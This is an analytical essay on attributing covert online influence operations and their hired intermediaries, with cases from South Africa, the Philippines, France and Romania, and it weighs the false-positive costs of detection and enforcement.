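| Insiders | Former staff, influencers, go-betweens | They may know only the person who hired them, or want to shift blame |
| Technical infrastructure | Hosting companies and platforms, though outsiders can see some of it | It points to whoever built a website, and strangers often share servers |
| Legal disclosure | Public registers of foreign agents or political advertisements | It covers only people who comply |

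The InfinitUs case is unusually strong because journalists and senators obtained several kinds of records. One kind alone usually leaves a gap that another has to fill.

*Maintaining friendly powers at all costs* (Layan and Peruchon, 2026) draws on 76 leaked internal documents from "the Company", a Russian network better known as Politology, whose work the Dark Clark operators claimed as their own. Account tables in the files list nearly a dozen South African influencers, at an average of $150 for each X post against the Democratic Alliance, a rival of the ruling African National Congress (ANC). Another document lists a local go-between on $1,200 a month who handled online newspapers and influencers with more than 100,000 followers.

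One of the influencers confirmed the going rate but denied working for Russians. He thought they would have approached influencers through a local intermediary. If so, the table and his denial could both be accurate.

European security sources and researchers authenticated the files, but genuine files can still contain false claims. The Company reported that one campaign had reached 3.6 million people. When the analysis firm Murmur Intelligence checked another campaign, "DA Racists", it found only 214 posts.

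Outside evidence can test particular details. One memo records a request for money for a film to mark the ANC's anniversary. A party adviser, whom the files list at $3,000 a month, denied meeting the agents and said there was no such film. But a film marking the anniversary, which he co-produced, came out in April 2025. Its release supports the memo's reference to a film but does not show that Russia funded it, and his co-producer says that they paid for it themselves. The ANC's secretary general also denies that the party ever asked for or received Russian support.

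Dates can help show whether a firm did the work it claims. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes a leaked report by Russia's Social Design Agency about a fake story that the Ukrainian president had bought luxury property abroad. The file's metadata gives a creation date of 9 June 2025, a few days after the fake appeared, so the agency could have written the report without having made the fake. A draft of the video from before publication would be much better evidence that the agency made it.

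Insiders sometimes contradict their alleged clients. When Daily Maverick (2025), a South African news site, contacted a man who posts for money, he cited his posts about ActionSA, a political party, as an example of paid work. ActionSA denies using paid accounts. The man or the party may be lying, or somebody may have paid him without telling the party.

### Two networks on the same pages

Outside researchers usually have to work without contracts or bank records. The best Philippine example is a June 2026 study by DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. DFRLab found two networks of fake profiles commenting on the same activists' Facebook pages, sometimes under the same post. The pages belonged to the League of Filipino Students, the labour federation Kilusang Mayo Uno, its chairperson and a former congresswoman.

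On 19 April 2026 the army killed two university students, among others, in a clash with the communist New People's Army. The army says all the dead were combatants, while student groups say the two students were civilians. The activists' posts about the killings attracted both networks.

One network accused the activists of being fronts for the communist insurgency, often with AI-generated images. Publicly accusing people of belonging to or supporting the insurgency is known in the Philippines as red-tagging. DFRLab counted 27 pages that this network had targeted. The other network used the activists' comment sections to attack President Marcos and promote Vice President Sara Duterte, but did not target the activists themselves.

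This difference in targets was the first clue that there were two separate operations. It didn't show that either was foreign, because plenty of Filipinos oppose Marcos. The profiles' histories were more useful. Some of the anti-Marcos profiles had earlier posted about drug use in the United States, one of them in Chinese, or had promoted visa-free travel to China. Two had uploaded the logo of a Telegram shop that sells Facebook profiles. Most of their comments didn't mention the killings, and one that did mention them misspelled a victim's name.

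DFRLab identified 50 of these profiles and connected them to Spamouflage, a pro-China network that Graphika first described in 2019 and Meta has attributed to Chinese law enforcement. The 50 profiles used the same hashtags as a larger group on Facebook, and that group shared hashtags and AI-generated images with X accounts that another think tank had already identified as part of Spamouflage. The hashtags are the weakest evidence because any protester can copy them. The identical images are better evidence, and the accounts had also spent the previous months advertising holidays in China, which few Filipino protesters would do.

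This was a crude foreign operation that used bought profiles and recycled personas, with no sign of local intermediaries. A Filipino firm would probably have avoided most of these mistakes, leaving DFRLab with much less evidence.

### The battalion and the missing contractor

The red-tagging network was harder to attribute because nothing about it looked unusual. DFRLab began with six pages created between 26 February and 24 April 2026. They had similar names, such as "Kasama LR True Colors" and "Cvsu Kilos Na Busted", and largely the same profiles liked, shared and commented on their posts. DFRLab was confident that the six pages belonged together.

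It then looked for connections to the army's 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion, which works against the insurgency in Southern Tagalog, a region south of Manila. It found five pieces of circumstantial evidence.

| What DFRLab found | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The page of the battalion's 3rd Company follows two of the network's pages, each with fewer than 200 followers | Soldiers may follow anti-communist pages out of interest |
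| The network's profiles engaged with pages in the name of the 2nd Company, one of which reposted a network page a day after it became active | Anyone can like a military page, and the page that reposted may not be official |
| Profiles that engaged with the six pages also follow "kula max", which took part in a one-day burst of identical anti-China posts on 31 October 2025 | This connects two campaigns but doesn't identify who ran them |
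| The 1st Company's page is one of only 35 followers of an account from that burst, and another such account follows two of the battalion's pages | Supporters of the unit may have run the accounts and told soldiers about them |
| Some accounts show a Civil-Military Operations patch, or list the armed forces or the battalion as their employer | Users can invent an employer, and similar battalions wear nearly the same patch |

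The follows by company pages are probably the best evidence, because only the people who run a page can make it follow another. Someone who wanted to frame the battalion could easily have used fake profiles to like its posts.

DFRLab argues that so many independent overlaps are hard to explain as coincidence. The strength of that argument depends on whether the overlaps really are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 4 to 1 against the battalion's involvement, and each overlap is twice as likely to appear if the battalion was involved. Five independent overlaps multiply the odds of involvement by 2⁵ = 32, which makes them 8 to 1 in favour, or about 89%. If the five amount to only two independent observations, the odds rise by a factor of 4, to even. These numbers are invented, but most of the real overlaps do depend on the same kind of signal, namely who follows or likes whom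 within one small circle of accounts.

For the same reason, DFRLab could not rule out a private contractor. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. A communications firm working for the battalion would probably have liked the same pages and posted the same images as soldiers would, so most of the evidence fit both explanations equally well. DFRLab took the possibility of a contractor seriously because Ong and Cabañes had found that advertising and PR people often design such campaigns. An invoice or a chat log could settle the question, but neither would appear on a public page.

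### What a confidence level means

DFRLab stated its conclusion with "moderate confidence". A confidence level describes how good the evidence for a judgement is. Readers often confuse it with how likely the claim is, which analysts express with words such as "probably". For example, someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Intelligence agencies commonly use "high confidence" to mean that good evidence from several sources agrees, "moderate confidence" to mean that the evidence is credible but thin or poorly corroborated, and "low confidence" to mean that it is fragmentary or doubtful.

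The exact wording of an attribution matters as much as its confidence level. DFRLab has moderate confidence that the battalion, or people affiliated with it, "may be connected to or supporting" the pages. Elsewhere in the study it makes a stronger claim, calling the network "likely affiliated" with the battalion or with individuals connected to it. It says the evidence does not establish that the armed forces as an institution ordered or approved the work. A headline such as "army ran troll network" would omit all of these limits.

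### Influencers from a marketplace

In other cases, investigators can see the hired workers clearly but not the client. On 6 May 2025, a group of South African accounts on X began attacking Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, for refusing Russia's proposed three-day ceasefire. DFRLab's *South African influencers-for-hire attack Zelenskyy for declining Victory Day ceasefire* (2025) counts 840 posts in about two hours, with about 290,000 views. The study gives the number of accounts as 42 in one place and 46 in others.

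The owners of twenty-nine of the accounts described themselves as influencers, and one had published her rates. At least four accounts belonged to people who advertised on Lit, a South African marketplace for hiring influencers. The accounts first used the hashtag #ZelenskIsWar, which misspells Zelensky's name, and soon switched to a corrected version. Both that hashtag and #May09Truce trended in South Africa. One account reposted the campaign's material 487 times and then immediately returned to promoting South African businesses.

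A sudden change of subject like this can be a sign of payment, and it was unusually visible here because the client wanted a trending hashtag. Some of the same accounts had pushed hashtags against Zelensky in March, before his planned visit to South Africa, but otherwise they had shown no consistent interest in the war.

DFRLab does not name a client, who could have been a Russian agency or a South African group that sympathised with Moscow. If the job went through Lit's platform, Lit would have records of the order and the payment. Four profiles can't prove that it did, since influencers also take work directly. The leaked Company files make a Russian client more plausible because they record payments to South African influencers, but the payments that Layan and Peruchon describe were for posts against the Democratic Alliance.

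### From a server to BlackCore

French investigators got further than this in investigating an operation against the municipal elections of March 2026, but they did not find the client either. The operation smeared the left-wing party La France Insoumise and three of its candidates for mayor. VIGINUM named it Rokh Solis and published a technical report on 11 June.

The investigation began with four websites registered between 9 and 19 February. They used Cloudflare, which hides a site's real server address, but they also ran on WordPress, which has a "pingback" feature that lets one blog check whether another has linked to it. When an investigator sends a pingback request, the server replies directly and reveals its address. VIGINUM found that the four sites shared a server address and a template, and that three of them had images whose metadata named the same author. It concluded with high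 confidence that the four formed a single set.

Other traces suggested a foreign operator. File names on one site contained Hebrew characters, and a TikTok account that promoted the operation was located in Israel. Some of the fake accounts had also shared posts from ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation. This doesn't implicate ELNET, because anyone can use fake accounts to share a real organisation's posts.

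These clues led VIGINUM to BlackCore, which presented itself online as a company selling influence services to governments. Its website claimed 1,600 fake profiles across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. BlackCore registered its web address in August 2025, the same month most of the fake X accounts changed their usernames. One of its servers hosted two other web addresses, which led to tools for managing invented personas.

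Some of the links are much weaker than others. VIGINUM connected BlackCore to a customer on the freelance marketplace Fiverr partly because a website ordered there used the same IP addresses as BlackCore's own site. Those are standard addresses of the website builder Wix, and a vast number of unrelated sites share them.

BlackCore apparently isn't in Israel's company register. The servers led to several companies with overlapping contacts, some registered and some not, but VIGINUM could not tell what part each had played. It had high confidence that the websites belonged together and thought an Israeli firm was "probably" behind them, but it could not establish exactly which one and had no evidence of who had ordered the work.

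VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, confirmed at a press conference that the client was unknown, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). He said operations in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York also appeared to have used the same methods. In Scotland, VIGINUM found 256 accounts that left 1,400 comments, mostly under posts by the first minister, his party and his government. A BlackCore web page about training for Angola's government suggests one possible customer, but that is little help in identifying who paid for a smear in Marseille.

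VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said in an interview with Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that the agency's open-source methods could not trace the operation back to a possible sponsor. Criminal investigators have stronger powers, since French courts can order searches and demand bank records. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of election interference in NYC, Scotland* reports that the authorities have opened an investigation into suspected crimes including foreign espionage and election fraud.

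VIGINUM could still call Rokh Solis foreign interference. Its definition has four criteria: a potential threat to the nation's fundamental interests, plainly false or misleading content, massive and deliberate distribution by artificial or automated means, and the direct or indirect involvement of a foreign state or a foreign non-state entity. The involvement of an Israeli contractor meets the last criterion even if a French rival of the candidates paid for everything. Meta's current policy classifies campaigns by where the operators live, so it could label a campaign run by local operators domestic even if a foreign client paid for it. Neither label shows who the client was.

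### How the EEAS sorts channels

The EEAS calls the digital footprint of a persistent operation, meaning its tools, accounts and habits, an "information manipulation set", and warns against confusing this with the state, organisation or person behind it. Analysts can therefore follow an operation such as Rokh Solis for years without claiming to know who controls it.

The EEAS also sorts channels by the strength of their link to a state. Official channels belong to the state, and state-controlled outlets are openly under its direction. State-linked channels have a hidden connection that investigators have found. State-aligned channels behave like the others, but nobody has shown a connection. According to EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project on disinformation, the evidence for a link can include public affiliation and financial records showing who funds a channel.

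Among the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in the incidents of 2025, EEAS classed 2.5% as official, 7% as state-controlled, 4.5% as state-linked and 86% as state-aligned. The size of the last group reflects the limits of the method, but sincere local sympathisers have reason to worry about being included in it. If an influencer in Manila took cash from Beijing and her neighbour repeated the same arguments for free, both could be classed as state-aligned. EEAS looks for systematic alignment and similar behaviour before it adds a channel, which should exclude most people who merely agree with Beijing, but it can't exclude an enthusiast who shares Chinese state media every day.

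### Making clients declare themselves

Disclosure laws are meant to make this detective work unnecessary by requiring the people involved to publish the relationship. The oldest well-known example, the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign client to register and to file their contracts and payments. A similar law in the Philippines would probably have required InfinitUs to publish its agreement with the Chinese embassy.

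A firm that wants to hide its client will not register. Prosecutors can then charge it with concealing the relationship, without having to prove that its posts were false or its profiles fake. They still need the contract or the bank transfer to prove the relationship, but the law gives them a reason to demand such records. The law does little about a freelancer who thinks her client is a local agency, because she believes she has nothing foreign to declare.

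Rules on political advertising have the same weakness. Ilahad, a page that the red-tagging network promoted, once ran a Facebook advertisement against a student group. Facebook removed the advertisement because it lacked the required political label, which would have shown the public who paid for it. By omitting the label, the operator lost the advertisement but stayed anonymous.

A 2024 French law against foreign interference went further than disclosure, adding criminal provisions as well as a register of people who try to influence French politics for foreign clients. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, a lawyer for one of the candidates Rokh Solis had targeted cited the law in a criminal complaint on 18 May 2026, along with defamation, identity theft and election offences.

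No Philippine bill against foreign interference had become law by October 2026, so prosecutors had to rely on older offences such as treason. A new law could also be ignored, as candidates ignored the country's rule on declaring paid influencers in 2022.

The main objection to such laws is that governments use them against critics, and Russia's law on "foreign agents" is the standard example. The EEAS reports that Russian authorities have used it, along with laws on extremism, treason and terrorism, against more than 1,000 people and organisations, who face frozen assets and long prison sentences. The figure doesn't show how many cases involved the foreign agent law alone. In 2024, Georgia passed a law requiring media outlets and civil society groups to register if they received more than 20% of their funding from abroad.

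The American law requires registration only when a foreign client directs or requests the work, while under the Georgian law foreign money was enough. If its funding threshold were low enough, a Philippine law modeled on Georgia's could cover PCIJ, which openly takes grants from the National Endowment for Democracy. Covering PCIJ would give official support to the Chinese embassy's complaint about its funding. A law modeled on the American one would not cover PCIJ unless a donor directed its journalism, but prosecutors would have to prove direction, which is the hardest part of every case above.

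The wording wouldn't remove the risk. Philippine officials already accuse legal activist groups, with little evidence, of working for the communist insurgency, and an offence of acting for a foreign power would give them another accusation to make. Requiring a contract, payment record or documented instruction before anyone could be listed would protect most critics, but many paid intermediaries would also avoid being listed, because influencers and their agencies rarely put anything in writing.

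## False positives and what they cost

Suppose 1,000,000 accounts post about Philippine politics, and the owners of 500 of them secretly take money for it. A platform runs a detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 400 of the paid accounts. It also flags 1% of the other 999,500, which is 9,995 accounts whose owners have done nothing wrong. Precision is

400 / (400 + 9,995) ≈ 4%

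so about 25 of every 26 people on the list are innocent. An error rate of 1% sounds low, but genuine accounts outnumber paid ones by almost 2,000 to one.

| False positive rate | Genuine accounts flagged | Paid accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,995 | 400 | 4% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 400 | 29% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 400 | 80% |
| 0.0044% | about 44 | 400 | 90% |

For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in 22,500 genuine accounts. Published methods have far higher error rates on difficult campaigns. In the Telegram experiment, the detector that compared meanings wrongly flagged 16.6% of real channels when it caught 80% of a quiet campaign. At that rate, the list above would include about 166,000 innocent people.

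It would also be hard to prove that a detector had reached the required accuracy. A tester would have to run it on roughly 67,000 accounts known to be genuine, and it would have to flag none of them, to be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below 0.0044%. The benchmark of 26 Twitter operations has about 303,000 control accounts, but nobody has checked that all of them are genuine.

The same detector is much more precise when investigators start from a lead. If a leaked document points to 1,000 accounts and 100 of them are paid, a detector that catches 80% of paid accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones will flag 80 paid accounts and nine genuine ones. About 90% of the flagged accounts would then be paid.

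### What human review changes

Platforms can have people check the accounts that the software flags. At ten minutes per account, one full-time reviewer would take about ten months to check all 10,395. Suppose she confirms 90% of the paid accounts and clears 95% of the genuine ones. She would then have confirmed 360 paid accounts and 500 genuine ones as paid, so more than half the people she confirmed would be innocent.

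A second reviewer of equal skill would reduce the list to 324 paid and 25 genuine accounts, a precision of 93%, but only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both read the same posts, a volunteer who campaigns tirelessly for a maritime law will probably look paid to both. Like classifiers, reviewers who see only public behaviour can't reliably distinguish paid from unpaid supporters who behave alike.

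Review helps most when the reviewer can consult evidence that was unavailable to the detector, such as the phone used to open the account or an agency's list of names. She can often confirm that an account holder exists and lives in Cebu, for example, but she can't rule out that someone paid him.

### Error rates that platforms publish

The best-measured error rates come from Meta and cover its moderation of posts in general. In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that about one removal in ten was a mistake. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the rate stayed about the same in the following quarter, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

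Neither report gives an error rate for CIB removals, and the general figure is a poor substitute. A second moderator can look at a photo and decide whether it breaks the rule on nudity, but deciding whether 40 profiles have one operator depends on login records, which outsiders can't see. CIB investigators work on a few networks at a time and may well be right more often than ordinary moderators, but the public can't check this.

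AI is taking over more of this work. Meta reported that in one test the latest large language models were better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. By March 2026 it had begun to deploy such models. It plans to use them more widely over the next few years, so that its staff will review fewer routine cases and focus more on sensitive ones.

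Celebrity impersonation is unusually easy to check because the real celebrity has an account for comparison, while a secretly paid resident has no such counterpart. Meta hasn't published an error rate for AI-led enforcement against covert campaigns, so its test provides little evidence about them.

Appeals could reveal mistakes, but Meta's two reports don't show how many people contest a CIB removal or how many win. According to Meta, the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, agreed in late 2025 to examine for the first time how it disables accounts. An appeal works best when the dispute is about identity, since a genuine person can send a passport, but someone suspected of taking secret payments has no comparable way to prove they didn't.

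### The protest with a fake co-host

Resisters, one of the Pages that Facebook removed on 31 July 2018, had created an event for a protest in Washington, "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", against a white nationalist rally that August. Five genuine Pages had joined as co-hosts. When Facebook disabled the event, about 2,600 users had shown interest and more than 600 had said they would attend, according to Meta.

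WPSU (2018) reported that Mark Lance of Shut It Down D.C., the coalition behind the protest, said activists had been planning it since June, at first offline. CBS News' *Protest organizers upset that Facebook disabled their event's page* quotes another organiser, Andrew Batcher, who said that everything on the event page had come from local people and called the removal censorship. April Goggans of Black Lives Matter DC feared that turnout would suffer while people tried to work out which events were real. She had spent 18 hours "having to prove we exist". Activists who spoke to HuffPost were also trying to show that they were not part of a Russian operation.

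Much of the argument was about an account from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the Reddit trolls, that had once been an administrator of the Resisters Page for seven minutes. Batcher called this "pretty meaningless infiltration". But it was only a lead, and Facebook removed the Page because it had concluded that the Page's administrators were using fake accounts.

Facebook's security chief, Stamos, thought the links to the agency were too weak to justify blaming Russia, partly because authentic political groups had interacted with the agency's content before. The company argued that it could enforce its rules without knowing who was responsible. It contacted the five other Pages and the people who had planned to attend.

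Even if Facebook was right that the administrators' accounts were fake, it also silenced legitimate organisers in Washington. Letting them continue under a different administrator would have been less damaging, but as EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out, they did not get that choice. Facebook had allowed this in 2010, after it removed "We Are All Khaled Said", an Egyptian page whose administrator used a false name. Non-governmental organisations intervened, and Facebook let the page return under a different administrator. The page later called for the protests of 25 January 2011.

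Meta's current rule on co-opted communities, which dates from December 2025, would have given the five co-hosts a much better case for keeping the event.

### A list of 644 accounts

Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that showed which topics a hidden list of Twitter accounts was promoting. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project based at the German Marshall Fund in Washington, ran it from August 2017 to December 2018. The Alliance described the accounts as linked to Russian influence activities. Nobody lost an account because of the dashboard, but many news organisations used it for stories about Russian bots.

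Twitter identified the listed accounts from the dashboard's data requests. Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair*, a hostile article based on Twitter's internal emails, reports that 36 of the 644 accounts were registered in Russia. Twitter staff found that most belonged to legitimate people, largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, wrote that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots".

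Finding 36 accounts registered in Russia doesn't prove that the other 608 were innocent, because Russian trolls posing as Americans would avoid registering there. Twitter's broader review is better evidence, since its staff could see far more than where an account was registered. They concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots".

In its defence, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet* says that an algorithm chose influential accounts from networks that engaged with Russian propaganda, and that the team did not review each one. The Alliance blames journalists and politicians for ignoring the project's warnings that the accounts might be linked "wittingly or unwittingly" and that some belonged to real users. It adds that Twitter later released data in which accounts tied to foreign operations mentioned #releasethememo, a hashtag at the centre of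 the dispute, over 5,000 times. The team had judged the Russian share of that hashtag to be very small.

The warnings were real, but the words "wittingly or unwittingly" made the label so broad that it was almost impossible to misapply. It covered both an employee of the Internet Research Agency and an American who shared an article from a Russian state outlet because he agreed with it. A method that uses such a broad category may have no false positives by its own definition, even though readers take every account on the list to be an agent.

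The project kept the names secret to protect people from harassment, and says that nobody lost the ability to speak because they were on the list. But because the list was secret, the people on it couldn't object. When Racket News contacted some of them, a 73-year-old in Florida asked how she could be a Russian bot. Roth had suggested giving the project an ultimatum to publish the list, but colleagues preferred not to challenge it in public.

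According to Fox News' *Matt Taibbi threatened with prison time for 'contradicting' testimony, Democrat claims*, The Washington Post later corrected stories that had relied on the dashboard, but the journalist behind the Racket News article thought the corrections were too weak. A reader who came to distrust claims about Russian bots because of this episode would have some reason to, but would also be easier to mislead about a real Russian campaign. The project's successor tracks only accounts that states openly run, which avoids guesswork about individuals but leaves out covert accounts and paid residents.

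### Romania's annulled vote

On 6 December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had won twelve days earlier. He had polled extremely low before the vote. The German broadcaster DW reported that coordinated accounts, recommendation algorithms and paid advertising had promoted him heavily on TikTok.

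Declassified intelligence files described 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became highly active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been mostly dormant. *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* reports that the files also described a Telegram channel that coordinated the material and paid Romanian influencers who promoted Georgescu, sometimes through neutral hashtags. TikTok supported part of this description. VSquare reported that the platform removed 27,217 fake accounts, run by a provider of fake interactions, that promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR.

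None of this identifies the client, because such a provider will sell to a foreign government or a local businessman. The network's accounts had 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three each, so its size is a poor guide to how many voters it reached.

The investigative outlet Snoop.ro soon offered a different explanation for some of the influencers. It reported that the centre-right National Liberal Party (PNL) had paid for a TikTok campaign about the qualities of a future president. According to Kroet (2024), in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*, the agency Kensington Communication had picked some 130 influencers for the campaign, which ended up helping Georgescu. A video that praises an ideal president without naming one can be used to promote any candidate, so influencers who thought they were doing ordinary paid work may have unwittingly taken part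 in a rival's campaign.

The evidence is still mixed. In their request to arrest the businessman Bogdan Peșchir, prosecutors allege that he put millions of euros into promoting Georgescu on TikTok, although the candidate had declared no campaign spending (Buciu, 2026, *Stenograme*). The agency Kensington denies taking money to promote Georgescu and calls the interior ministry's report hasty (Codruț, 2026, *Kensington Communication spune că nu a luat bani*). It filed its own complaint in 2024. Prosecutors were still working on that case in December 2026 (Neag, 2026, *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate*).

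The court's published reasons for the annulment did not depend on a Russian client. According to dev.ua's *The court explained that the results of the presidential election in Romania*, the court found that voters had been misinformed and that one candidate had gained an advantage by getting around election law and abusing social media algorithms. Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*, reported that on 27 November 2026 President Nicușor Dan said the annulment was about undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence. He had promised a report on the annulment a year and a half earlier and was still answering questions about it.

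This is a reasonable defence, since a candidate who hides his spending breaks the rules no matter who paid, but it doesn't settle whether cancelling the vote was proportionate. The cancellation discarded the ballots of everyone who had voted, most of whom had taken no money and run no fake accounts. The presidency and AUR were still arguing about it in November 2026, when AUR presented its own report and the presidency replied that the report brought "no new arguments" (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*).

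A mistaken claim of foreign direction can also have diplomatic consequences. If the Philippines expelled a Chinese diplomat over posts that a Filipino politician had paid for, a later correction would not easily repair the relationship, and China could cite the mistake whenever the Philippines made an accurate accusation.

### The army captain and the mothers

In 2020, the Philippine armed forces asked Facebook to restore Hands Off Our Children, a Page with more than 20,000 followers that described itself as a group of mothers fighting terrorist recruitment. Facebook had let DFRLab examine part of the network before removing it, and the outside evidence supports the company's decision more than the military's first response did.

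DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to the Philippine military* (2020) identifies Captain Alexandre Cabales, head of the Army Social Media Center, as an administrator of a private group linked to an advocacy Page that Facebook removed. Other Pages in the network repeatedly promoted the Page's posts, and a video accusing the communist New People's Army of recruiting in schools drew over a million views. Two days after the removal, a military spokesman admitted that Cabales maintained the Page, according to VERA Files' *Writer Krizette Laureta Chu falsely claims fact-checkers ‘took down’ advocacy FB page* (2020).

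That doesn't mean the mothers were invented. Retired Analyst (2020), a blog that reposted a story from the government's news agency, quotes one of them, Relissa Lucena, as saying she did not know why Facebook had acted. The story also reported that members' private accounts had disappeared. The blog is weak evidence, but sincere parents and an army officer could easily have used the same Page.

When an operation is run for a government, Facebook's rules call for removing everything on the platform connected with the operation or with the people and organisations behind it. Many of the accounts DFRLab examined were long-standing personal accounts that seemed to belong to serving soldiers. A rule this broad prevents the operators from returning through an officer's private profile, but it also removes profiles that people used to talk to their families.

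SunStar's *Duterte hits removal of FB pages vs insurgency* (2020) reported that President Rodrigo Duterte responded on television on 28 September. He told Facebook that it could not stop him "from espousing the objectives of government" and asked "what is your purpose here in my country?" He wanted to meet its executives. Facebook declined to comment, according to BusinessWorld's *Duterte blasts Facebook after military, police pages taken down*. Manila Today printed Facebook's usual defence, that it judges behaviour and not content, alongside the Philippine human rights group Karapatan's praise for the removal.

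Duterte's reminder that the company operated with his permission amounted to a threat. A platform that expects this reaction has a commercial reason to look less closely at governments than at marketing firms.

The dispute also harmed Facebook's three fact-checking partners in the country, including VERA Files, which review individual claims and had no role in removing the Page. Krizette Laureta Chu, a newspaper writer with over 256,000 followers, posted that fact-checkers had taken it down, and her post drew at least 13,000 interactions.

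### Red-tagging and the danger of a false accusation

Red-tagging is the public accusation of ties to the communist insurgency. Human Rights Watch, quoted by DFRLab, warned in 2020 that people accused this way were at greater risk, "including of being targeted for killing".

The network that Facebook removed that September engaged in red-tagging. Its Pages spread a doctored photograph of Sarah Elago, a young member of Congress, in a prison line-up with a sign labeling her a recruiter for the insurgents. She filed a complaint with investigators in July. The activists Randall Echanis and Zara Alvarez were murdered in August. DFRLab presents the killings as extreme examples of what red-tagging can lead to, though it doesn't trace either one to a particular post.

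An accusation of being paid by Beijing similarly concerns something hidden, so the accuser can explain away a lack of evidence, and the accused can't prove they weren't paid. If the list of 10,395 accounts from the example leaked under the heading "suspected foreign agents", it would name 9,995 innocent people, some of whom would probably already have enemies looking for a reason to report them.

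Fear of red-tagging can also make real accounts look fake. An activist who expects threats may lock her profile, delete old photographs or use an invented name, all of which analysts treat as signs of a fake account. DFRLab found similar signs, few posts and strict privacy settings, on profiles in the network that attacked activists in 2026. A detector trained on such signs could flag a campaign's victims along with its operators.

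### What missed operations cost

Caution about removing accounts also harms people. The Pages that DFRLab examined in 2020 had posted 5,548 times over five years, and their 374 videos had 25 million views. Karapatan had asked Facebook to investigate online red-tagging on 9 June 2020, 15 weeks before Facebook removed the Pages. In a later study of a similar network, DFRLab noted Amnesty International's 2024 finding that Meta had consistently failed to remove red-tagging that incited hatred and violence.

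People harmed by a missed operation seldom know the cause. Elago could see the doctored picture, but a parent who decided against a Chinese vaccine in 2020 could not tell whether the posts that influenced her came from an air force base in Florida. InfinitUs's profiles stayed up for about five years and helped to harass a legislator. Someone whose account disappears at least knows it happened, so complaints about wrongful removals will tend to be louder than complaints about missed campaigns, regardless of which does more damage.

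Nobody has measured the harm from false positives and the harm from missed campaigns on the same scale, but the harm from a miss clearly varies. Investigators can leave a campaign of flattering comments that nobody likes or shares online for another month while they check it, but they may not have that long if a campaign names students as terrorists.

### Choosing a response

How sure an investigator needs to be depends on what she intends to do. If p is the chance that a flagged account really belongs to a paid participant, H the harm of acting against an innocent person, and B the benefit of acting against a paid one, acting does more good than harm when

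p > H / (H + B)

If a mistake does as much harm (H) as a correct decision does good (B), the probability p that the decision is correct must be above 50% to justify acting. If the harm is nine times the good, p must be above 90%, and if it is 99 times the good, above 99%. Nobody can assign exact values to H and B, but the threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do, so a score that justifies asking a question may not justify a ban. A campaign that endangers people has a larger B, which lowers the threshold.

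| Response | What a mistake does to an innocent person | Can anyone undo it? | What it does to a paid resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private request to disclose payment | Takes a few minutes, and may frighten her | Mostly | Works only if she answers honestly |
| Reduced reach | Hides her posts, perhaps without her knowledge | Yes, but not after the debate has ended | Reduces what the client is paying for |
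| Public label | Marks her as dishonest or disloyal | Only partly, because screenshots survive | Warns readers, who may not care |
| Removal | Takes away her posts, contacts and any income from the account | Partly, if she wins an appeal | Costs her the account, though the client can hire someone else |
| Prosecution | Can mean legal bills, detention or prison | Hardly | Can reach the client if documents name it |

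Of these, only a private request seems defensible for a list with 29% precision, and even then about 1,000 innocent people would receive a message. At 4% precision, almost 10,000 would, and if they all supported the same law, they could reasonably suspect intimidation. A paid influencer can lie, but a freelancer who has been deceived about her client could tell the truth and perhaps learn something. A false answer would also give the platform a firmer reason to act if documents turned up later.

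Reducing an account's reach leaves it online, but a person who doesn't know about the restriction can't appeal. According to Racket News, Twitter already had lists in 2017 that kept accounts out of trends and search results. A platform could instead keep a suspicious hashtag off the trending list and leave the individual accounts alone. That would deny a client the publicity they paid for while letting everyone keep posting, but a genuine protest movement would lose the same publicity if the platform misjudged it.

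Labels vary more than any other response in the harm they can do. A platform can check a label such as "This Page has managers in Nigeria", but "Linked to China" is an accusation that could be more dangerous for a Filipino activist than losing the account. A label can safely describe a missing advertising disclosure, for example, without guessing at someone's loyalties.

Removing an account is easiest to justify when its identity is false, because login records can support the finding and a genuine owner can disprove it. Similar behaviour alone is a poor reason to remove accounts, because the accounts that form the densest group are often innocent. When a Page has both real and fake administrators, changing the administrators would usually do less harm than deleting the Page. A resident who posts under her own name should keep her account unless the platform has evidence that she broke a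 specific rule, such as the one on labelling paid content.

Prosecutors need the strongest evidence, and they work slowly. The Romanian court made its decision twelve days after the vote, but two years later prosecutors had still not finished investigating what had happened to the National Liberals' campaign.
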